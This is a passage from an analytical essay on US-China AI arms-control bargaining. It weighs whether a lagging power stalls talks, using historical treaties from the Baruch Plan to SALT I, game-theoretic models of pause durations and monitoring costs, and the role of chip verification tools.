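A wider gap might not lead China to negotiate either. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can keep control of frontier models, it may put good-enough AI into military and factory hardware and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and argues that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a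 mutual deal. Such a threat would work by making the absence of a deal look worse for China, and Washington could issue it without first widening the gap.

Others question whether Beijing needs so much persuading. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank deeply suspicious of China's aims, says that China strongly prefers international arms control for AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats a dialogue about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation. If the talks covered only dangers that both countries share, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, an agreement might not change the balance of power, and neither side would have much reason to stall.

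Contrary to McGuire, the Institute for Law & AI contends that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers would get transformative AI at around the same time and neither would upset the balance. This is a good argument that a close race makes agreement more valuable, but a laggard that expects to draw level next year still has a reason to wait, because it can expect better terms then.

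A side that waits for its lead to grow also accepts another year or more of racing. In September McGuire himself cited warnings from leading American AI companies that people could soon lose control of advanced models. In the example, a leader that puts the risk from another year of racing above 12.5 per cent should sign now, even if it is certain that its lead will grow.

A frightening event could raise both governments' estimates of that risk. McGuire notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the two governments signed two agreements the following year. He does not want to rely on a similar shock, since it might be a catastrophe.

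### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union was catching up. On 14 June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, but only after each stage of international control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, adds that Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violations.

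Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and enforcement afterwards. Each order would have required one side to trust the other. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union accept controls while the United States still had its bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

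Moscow refused, as the model predicts for a laggard that is catching up. Soviet scientists were secretly developing a bomb, helped by information that spies had obtained from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where American scientists had designed theirs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin, who was close to having his own bomb, would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might lock in the American advantage, even briefly.

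Some American officials also thought that waiting would help their side. They increasingly believed that the United States could and should keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and Leslie Groves, who had led the project to build it, doubted that the Soviets could soon build their own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin's private cables complicate this explanation. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely. When the Americans criticised the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, Molotov suggested adding special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

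Holloway warns that the Soviet counter-proposal does not mean Soviet leaders thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and a reasoned counter-proposal would help prevent the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If Gromyko was right, Stalin was not stalling for better terms, because he would have rejected any that ruled out a Soviet bomb.

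Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites another explanation, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. A government with that objection might have refused whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

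The Soviet Union improved its position by refusing the Baruch Plan, since the American nuclear monopoly ended about three years after Baruch's speech. But it did not get a better version of international control, and both countries kept building bombs. The case is therefore better evidence that a lagging side will reject a freeze when it is catching up than that waiting will bring it a better deal.

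The nuclear comparison may also overstate how much an AI laggard can expect to gain by catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably strike back, whereas they see no obvious plateau for AI. A modest nuclear arsenal could cancel much of the American advantage, but a country that matches today's best AI models may find that the leader already has better ones.

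### The naval ratios of 1922

Japan faced the opposite prospect in 1921, when it was behind the United States at sea and likely to fall further behind. At the Washington Conference, which ran from November 1921 to February 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers considered 70 per cent of the American total essential to national security, but the treaty gave Japan 60. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted it because Japan could not afford to outbuild the United States. Without a treaty, Japan might have ended up with a smaller share.

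Waiting would probably have worsened Japan's terms, so its decision fits the rule. But by the same rule the United States should have waited, since it had the money and shipyards to pull further ahead. It didn't have the political support to use them. After an expensive war the public wanted disarmament, and Congress was reluctant to pay for many more battleships. Without an agreement, the United States would therefore have done worse than its industrial strength suggested.

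McGuire finds it encouraging that Japan, the trailing power, accepted an inferior position without a disaster to frighten it. But the United States did not first spend years widening its lead. The prospect of what it could build seems to have been enough to persuade Japan, though Japan could not be sure that Congress would pay for it.

The U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* adds that American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its diplomats and knew the lowest ratio it would accept. This helps explain why Japan got 60 per cent instead of 70, but not why it preferred a treaty to a race. In the example, a leader that knew the laggard would settle for anything above 20 would have no reason to offer 30.

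In return for accepting the lower ratio, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which would make it harder for their larger fleets to operate near Japan. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes the naval treaty as part of a wider attempt to create a new order in the Asia-Pacific, alongside a separate treaty on the status of China. Japan was judging the whole settlement, and its terms were better than the ratio alone suggests.

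Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. Admiral Katō Kanji led the opposition, and a faction of the navy campaigned for a fleet equal to those of the United States and Britain in the western Pacific. By the mid-1930s they had prevailed. On 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of a naval conference in London, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of that year. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they could beat Japan in any race. Neither side now thought it needed the treaty, and a new naval race began.

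## Does the laggard's delay leave an agreement less time to hold?

In the bargaining example, an agreement keeps its full value once signed. A real agreement might break down, and how soon could depend on how close the rivals were when they signed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two countries can maintain a verified freeze in place before cheating becomes too hard to deter. Gan concludes that the time is limited even if nobody cheats, and that it is generally shorter between rivals that are more alike.

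A *breakout* is a secret or sudden advance by one party while the other still observes the cap. The *response window* is the time a state has to detect a breakout and answer it before it becomes decisive. In Gan's main case, the laggard might break out, and its breakout becomes decisive when it catches up with the leader's frozen models. The response window is therefore the time the laggard needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart development.

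### How quickly could the laggard catch up?

In the simplified example of monthly progress, the laggard kept its speed after the leader stopped, so it took eight months to close an eight-month gap. Gan assumes that the laggard would slow down as it catches up. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, but diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so the laggard has less to copy as it gets closer.

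Let a be the monthly progress from the laggard's own research, G₀ the gap when the leader stops, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The catch-up time T* is then

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the laggard's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. Suppose the laggard is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. If u is about 3.9, diffusion initially supplies 80 per cent of the laggard's progress, and it takes 12 months to catch up. It closes about 4.1 months of the gap in the first half-year and 1.9 in the second, by the end of which it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

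Gan inferred the amount of diffusion from two estimates rather than measuring it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For these estimates to be consistent, diffusion would have to account for 94 per cent of the laggard's progress if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. If a laggard six months behind needed only six months to catch up, the formula would mean that it gained nothing from diffusion, and a pause would be much harder to enforce.

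A leader could lengthen the catch-up time by guarding its methods better. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up over time, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, raises it to 13.5 months. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either measure.

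### What would it take to deter a breakout?

Gan treats the pause as a game in which each government chooses whether to pause or advance. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do best by advancing while the other waits. The example gives each government these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This side pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This side advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

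The model assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values of survival and control, so the dates that follow illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

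If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and the laggard gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery in time is q, a breakout gives the laggard 3.2 − 2.2q on average, compared with 2.5 for complying, so the laggard does better by complying once q reaches 32 per cent.

That standard is low, because a laggard that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, a leader would need six times as much monitoring. This is more than three times what the governments in the example would pay for, even at the start of the pause.

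Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times per month it would expose a continuing breakout. The chance of at least one such finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterring a breakout requires a chance of at least 32 per cent, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 is how much better a successful breakout is than a race and 1.5 is how much better a mutual pause is than a race. The least monitoring that deters a breakout is therefore 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.

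Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 per unit of m, so the most they will fund is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Deterring a breakout takes at least 0.383/w findings per month, where w is the number of months the leader has. The two limits are equal when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If the leader has less time than that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

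A longer window makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. If each government expects the other to race regardless of what it signs, both will still race. The price of 27 also leaves out the security risk of letting in a rival's inspectors. If that risk raised the effective price above 47, no pause could begin even with a 12-month window.

### Why does the window shrink?

During the pause neither side trains better models, so the visible gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A laggard that waits two years before cheating can therefore do research four times as fast as it could when the pause began, and closes the same gap in less time.

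| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the pause can hold. A fixed standard of detecting a breakout within ten months would fail even sooner. It would be enough at the start, but a laggard that broke out in month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months.

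Halving the price of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, and the pause can hold until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the pause is due to end at month 36, too soon afterward for the laggard to catch up. Doubling the price raises the critical window to 13.79 months, so the pause cannot begin. A slow response also shortens the time the pause can hold, to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

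The window shrinks because research capacity grows. In this model, halting hardware growth would therefore keep the window open, though Davidson suggests a halt for other reasons.

Gan probably gives the cheat too many chips, because the secret programme is as large as the laggard's ordinary one. If inspectors were counting chips, a cheat would have to rely mainly on those it had hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. If China could hide all of them and used nothing else, its own research would run at about 58 per cent of full speed, and by the formula above its catch-up time would rise from 12 months to between 15 and 16. If it could not add to the hidden stock, the window would hardly shrink as the pause went on.

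Whether the shrinking window matters depends on the value of a temporary lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the laggard breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The laggard overtakes the leader's frozen models, but then it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If the aim is to reach that level first, this breakout achieves little. The model applies to a contest in which even a brief lead is dangerous, for example because a state could use it to launch a crippling cyberattack.

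### What if the rivals are closer together?

Gan brings the rivals closer in two ways. In the first, the laggard is still six months behind but relies less on diffusion and more on its own research. It catches up sooner because its research, unlike diffusion, does not fade as the gap closes.

In the second case, the two are equal in capability and compute. Any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so catch-up time can no longer define the window. Gan instead assumes that a breakout becomes decisive when its lead reaches a certain number of months of full-speed progress. The price of monitoring is 27 throughout.

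| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of laggard's progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months apart, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, none from diffusion | 6.0 | Cannot begin |
| Six months apart, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | Cannot begin |
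| Equal, six-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Cannot begin |
| Equal, nine-month lead decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

The laggard in the main case is weaker than China appears to be. Its own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China has roughly a fifth of the leader's compute, which in Gan's model would give a laggard 45 per cent of the leader's research speed. That is close to the row in which 41 per cent of the laggard's progress comes from diffusion and the pause fails after two and a half months.

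National totals may exaggerate the danger, though. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, and that what matters is the compute in a single project. DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute. China might look more like the laggard in the main case while its companies work separately than if the government pooled their chips for a secret programme.

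Cheaper monitoring can decide whether close rivals are able to start a pause at all. If the laggard is six months behind and has equal compute, the window is 4.4 months, which is too short when the price of monitoring is 27 but long enough at half that price. By Gan's formula for this case, the window would fall below the 3.45 months required at the halved price after about five months. If the rivals are equal and a six-month lead is decisive, halving the price would allow a pause of about 11 months.

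Plan A's pause, which Gan dates from 2035 to 2040, would be in roughly this position, since Chinese companies would have caught up by then. If a 12-month lead were decisive and compute kept doubling every six months, the window between equals would shrink to about a month after four years. A pause that long would need very cheap monitoring, much slower growth in compute, or some deterrent other than restarting the race.

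### Can a race be too dangerous to restart?

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the leader would respond to one. In the main example it would, since restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But the chance of catastrophe in a race is 40 per cent in that example and 80 per cent in Gan's simulation of AI development. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather fall behind than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the laggard from cheating.

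Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and in the simulation the leader becomes willing to restart the race after 6.1 months. At the usual price of monitoring, the agreement can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The two countries would have to comply for the first six months without an effective deterrent, or find another way to make a race survivable before they paused.

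An agreement can hold for less time when the race is less dangerous. Gan also tries a version in which the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28 per cent. The leader would resume the race from the first day, but the pause prevents less harm, so neither side will pay much to enforce it. The agreement can hold until month 0.1, or about three days, and until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The main example's 18.9 months therefore depends on a race that is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that nobody would resume it.

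The two countries could make the pause last longer by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the remaining risk under a 36-month pause by about a third. In the main example, that cut raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, lowers the critical window to 5.44 months, and extends the pause from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Checking the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the pause would still last longer than before if that cost rose by less than 27 per cent.

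Extra months could be very valuable. In the high-risk simulation, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than any human scientist can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 per cent with a 24-month pause, most likely because the laggard later completes its own, less safe development.

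### What does this imply for stalling?

Gan does not model when talks begin, so any conclusion about stalling is an inference. Delay alone need not shorten the window. In the version of the model without diffusion, the window at the start of a pause depends only on the lag and the ratio between the two sides' research capacity. If neither changes while the governments talk, a pause that begins a year late starts with the same window.

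The danger is that the laggard catches up during the delay. In that same version, with monitoring at its usual price, a pause can begin only if the laggard is at least 4.9 months behind when it has a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months when it has half, and 11.6 months when it has as much as the leader. China is somewhere between three and nine months behind. If that lag shrank while China also acquired more chips, the two countries might no longer be able to afford to enforce a pause. China would have more bargaining power by then, but the agreement it could improve would be harder to keep.

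An opposite effect could outweigh this one. A laggard that has caught up can expect a larger share of control if the two sides race. This makes it easier to keep in a pause, because it has less to gain from a breakout and more to gain from cooperation. The main example gives each side half of the control. If the leader expected 55 per cent instead, the pause could hold only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. At 45 per cent, it could hold until month 25.7.

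Gan reports the effects of a smaller gap and of more equal stakes only separately. Combined, they could lengthen or shorten an agreement. A laggard six months behind a leader that expects 60 per cent of the control will keep to a pause for 2.9 months, whereas equal rivals can keep to one for 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, equal rivals cannot begin a pause. Stalling until parity therefore shortens the agreement only if the lost response time matters more than the laggard's larger stake in cooperating.

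Even when delay leaves an agreement less time to hold, the laggard may want to stall. In the earlier bargaining example, it could get 30 points from a deal today. If the gap closed over the next year, it could expect 30 from racing and 40 from a deal. Suppose that the year carries a 5 per cent risk of losing everything, and that a deal signed today would last but a later one would collapse after delivering only part of its 10-point advantage over racing. The laggard would still do better by waiting if the later deal delivered more than about a sixth of that advantage. Most of the harm from a short-lived agreement would fall on the leader, whose position without a deal would have worsened from 60 to 50.

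The price of monitoring would matter more to a late agreement like this than to an early one. In Gan's main case, halving the price extends a pause that could have lasted a year and a half anyway. When the laggard has matched the leader's compute and is six months behind, halving the price allows a short pause where none would otherwise be possible. A government that intends to catch up before it signs therefore has a particular interest in making verification cheap.

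## Does ready verification shorten the stalling?

Governments that do not want a limit on their weapons often object that nobody could check it. If verification were ready, they would need another reason to refuse, which should shorten the talks. But tools that make a deal easier to enforce may also make its terms matter for longer, which gives each side more reason to hold out for better ones. Inspectors may also learn things that make a country easier to attack. The best test is the US-Soviet negotiation over nuclear missiles, because satellites could count the missiles years before the two governments agreed to limit them.

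### What ready tools could speed up

The talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s support the optimistic view. ACDA (2025), a formerly confidential history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes how the talks stalled over underground tests, which instruments could not always tell from earthquakes. In April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1962 the two Western governments had also offered a ban covering only tests in the air, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused at first, but signed such a ban on 5 August 1963.

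Negotiators took a year to agree to ban the nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and more than three decades to agree to ban the rest. Moscow had also become more willing to make concessions after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, so verification was not the only influence.

Ready tools would also save time after an agreement was signed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that before rivals could rely on a security processor attached to each AI chip, they would have to agree on its design, watch the factories that made it and keep a register of the chips. A government that feared a hidden back door might reject any existing design and insist that both sides develop a new one together. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled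 one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

Either side could drag out every one of these steps. Aarne and Petrie suggest reducing the need for trust by putting two processors in each device, one from each side, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. Friedman points out that even with working hardware, the two governments would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips each side has, the inspectors, and the rules for judging evidence. A government that wanted to delay could dispute any of those, so the tools are ready only when both sides have accepted them.

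The third advantage is that others would learn more from a refusal. When nobody can check a limit, a government that dislikes the terms can cite the risk of cheating, just as one that really fears cheating would. Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the American military's complaints about monitoring in the first strategic arms talks were often an acceptable cover for disliking the deal. If good verification tools were available, allies and voters would find that excuse harder to believe.

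### Holding out for better terms

The main argument of Fearon's article is that the conditions that make a deal easier to enforce can also delay it. Political scientists had generally expected states to cooperate more easily if they cared about the future and could detect cheating. Fearon agrees that both conditions help with enforcement. But if a deal will last, better terms are worth more, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

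Economists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. In Fearon's version, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each year without a deal, state 1 loses c₁ and state 2 loses c₂. Whichever state gives in first accepts the deal it likes less, and both then have to keep to it.

Suppose that either deal gives the two states benefits that add up to 1 a year, and that the better deal is worth D more a year to each side than the worse one. If r is the rate at which governments discount the future, and nobody gives in at the start, the average wait is

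D / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)].

At every moment, each side weighs what it loses by waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival is about to give in. The side that outlasts its rival gains D in every future year, which is worth D/r today. When governments care more about the future, r is smaller and this gain is worth more today. Waiting is then worthwhile even if the rival is unlikely to give in soon, so both sides hold out for longer.

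In Fearon's example, D is 1, each side loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10 per cent. The average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is 63 per cent. If r were 2 per cent, the average wait would be five years and the chance of agreement within the first year would be 18 per cent. Doubling both sides' costs would then cut the average wait from five years to two and a half. A government that came to see an AI race as more dangerous would therefore have less reason to hold out.

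The quality of monitoring does not appear in this formula. It matters in a separate condition, which determines whether a deal can be enforced at all. A deal holds if, for each side,

r × (time needed to detect and answer cheating) ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)],

where a is what that side would get each year from undetected cheating, c is its yearly cost of having no deal, and z is its yearly benefit from the deal. Add to Fearon's example a value of 20 for a. The side with the worse deal gets nothing from it beyond avoiding the cost of 5, so z is 0 and the limit is ln(25/20), or 0.223. With r at 10 per cent, the deal can survive a detection time of up to 2.2 years.

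New tools that cut the detection time from three years to two would therefore make a deal enforceable and give the governments a reason to start bargaining seriously. Cutting it further, from two years to a month, would not shorten the average wait. Even so, a slow negotiation is better than one that nobody takes seriously. In this model, verification can remove one cause of delay without resolving the disagreement over terms.

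Ready verification could worsen the disagreement over terms if it made agreements last longer. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when there is less time left to benefit from cooperating. In Gan's main case, halving the price of monitoring makes a pause last about a year longer. Both sides would be bound by the terms for longer, so they would have more reason to fight over them.

Fearon cautions that the result may not always hold, because negotiators usually have more than two deals to choose from. If they can offer any compromise and each knows what the other wants, standard models predict that they will agree at once. If each is unsure how much delay hurts the other, some models predict long waits, because a government that can tolerate delay may hold out to prove it, but other models do not. Fearon also admits that it is hard to measure how much leaders care about the future.

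Historical evidence suggests that talks can stall even when monitoring is not the main difficulty. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. But Fearon points out that this kind of evidence is biased, since governments seldom negotiate seriously unless they already expect to be able to enforce the result.

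The side that is ahead in an arms race can hold out, as can the side that is behind. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. That summer the United States proposed "Open Skies", under which each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air. According to Fearon, Dulles supported this plan for better verification mainly because it would relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States continued a race that was going well.

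### When inspectors are a threat

A government may also refuse inspection because it fears what the inspectors will learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible.

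In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring had no effect on a state's security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result concerns whether an acceptable deal exists, so it is compatible with Fearon's explanation of why states may be slow to choose one. Coe and Vaynman leave out the delay that Fearon studies, because a state in their model that rejects an offer goes straight to war or an arms race and cannot wait for a better one.

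They test the argument on three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams while it was helping his opponents. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding something. Refusing inspection is therefore good evidence of bad faith only when inspection would be safe for the country that refuses.

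Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Checking armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

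The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show how a better verification tool can help. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most secret factories. American engineers later developed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile plant that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The sensor could tell the two apart by measuring part of each missile inside its canister, without showing inspectors the rest.

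The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Verification was one of the last disputes, still open weeks before the signing, after they had agreed which missiles to eliminate. A verification tool that protected secrets probably did shorten these talks. A change in Moscow also helped. Gorbachev's government had decided that its generals were resisting inspection largely to hide disorganisation in the army.

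For AI, this suggests that a verification tool's readiness depends on what it keeps hidden as well as what it detects. Counting chips would reveal less about a country's models than examining its training runs would, but even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets.

### Could the delay move into the talks?

Ready verification could give a laggard that is catching up a reason to delay a freeze in place, though this is an inference that neither Fearon nor Coe and Vaynman make. If the tools take a year to build after signing, the laggard can sign today, keep advancing for that year, and enter the freeze with a smaller gap. If the tools are ready, it has to stop advancing as soon as it signs, so it may prefer to wait until it has caught up as far as it wants.

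Suppose the laggard is eight months behind, closes half a month of the gap every month, and can sign whenever it likes. When it signs depends on how long it wants to keep advancing.

| How long the laggard wants to advance | Gap at that point | If tools take a year to build | If tools are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 months | Signs now, freeze starts in month 12 | Signs now, freeze starts now |
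| 6 months | 5 months | Signs now, freeze starts in month 12 | Signs in month 6, freeze starts in month 6 |
| 12 months | 2 months | Signs now, freeze starts in month 12 | Signs in month 12, freeze starts in month 12 |
| 16 months | None | Signs in month 4, freeze starts in month 16 | Signs in month 16, freeze starts in month 16 |

Having verification ready brings the freeze forward only if the laggard wants to keep advancing for less time than the tools would take to build. Otherwise the freeze starts on the same date and only the signing comes later. That delay can still do harm, because a crisis or a new president can end talks more easily than they can end a signed agreement. A laggard that is catching up would want verification to be cheap, for the reasons in Gan's model, but might prefer that it not be ready too early.

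Under a common ceiling, the roles are reversed. When verification tools are ready, the laggard has no reason to wait, because it may keep advancing after it signs. If the tools still had to be built, a year spent building them would give the leader another year in front.

### Johnson's freeze proposal of 1964

On 21 January 1964, in a public message to the disarmament conference in Geneva, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a "verified freeze" on the numbers and characteristics of their strategic nuclear weapons. The United States had roughly four times as many intercontinental missiles, so a freeze would have preserved its large lead. Johnson (1964) said the same day, in *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, that he hoped for further and more far-reaching agreements.

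The verification was not ready. According to American records in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Pentagon was still circulating a paper on the "Basic Elements of a Freeze" in late February, a month after Johnson had proposed one. In a January 1964 memorandum, also in the State Department records, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recommended presenting most of the new disarmament proposals as examples of what the administration was ready for, while detailed work on them continued.

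The Soviet Union refused the proposal, and on 28 July a British minister told Parliament that its continued refusal was why there had been no progress (Hansard, 1964). It objected to the inspections, but it also had a reason to dislike the terms, which Coe and Vaynman note would have left it behind in numbers of weapons.

In March the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had told an American official that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". Dobrynin was talking about American proposals to inspect nuclear plants that were closing, but the same principle would have ruled out Johnson's freeze, which would have brought in inspectors without removing any missiles. But Coe and Vaynman report that at one stage of the freeze talks the Soviet Union itself proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

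A senior American official told John Newhouse, a historian of the arms talks whom Coe and Vaynman cite, that the inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Officials worried that inspectors might learn about American warheads, but they also thought they could not be sure of Soviet compliance without inspections. The proposal therefore had serious defects in both its terms and its verification, and the events of 1964 cannot show which mattered more.

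### From Glassboro to SALT I

The verification problem eased first. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. In 1963, according to ACDA, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remarked that each side could now photograph the other by satellite. In March 1967 Johnson told an audience in Tennessee that, thanks to satellites, the United States knew how many missiles its enemy had.

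Three months later Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged Kosygin to agree to limits on missile defences. Kosygin thought it unreasonable to restrict weapons that protected people, and would not set a date for talks. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow and the United States had not yet deployed any, so the Americans were asking to limit weapons in which their rival was ahead. The Soviet Union was still behind in intercontinental missiles but was building them quickly.

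The Soviet Union agreed to talks in the summer of 1968. Johnson was about to announce a summit to open them when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and he canceled the summit. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) finally began in November 1969, under President Richard Nixon. By then the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

| Year | Could the missiles be counted? | Who was ahead? | What happened |
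|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Partly; Washington still wanted inspectors | United States, by a wide margin | Moscow rejected the freeze |
| 1967 | Yes, by satellite | United States, but the gap was closing fast | Kosygin would not set a date for talks |
| 1969 | Yes, by satellite | Neither, in intercontinental missiles | Talks began |
| 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in warheads | The two governments signed SALT I |

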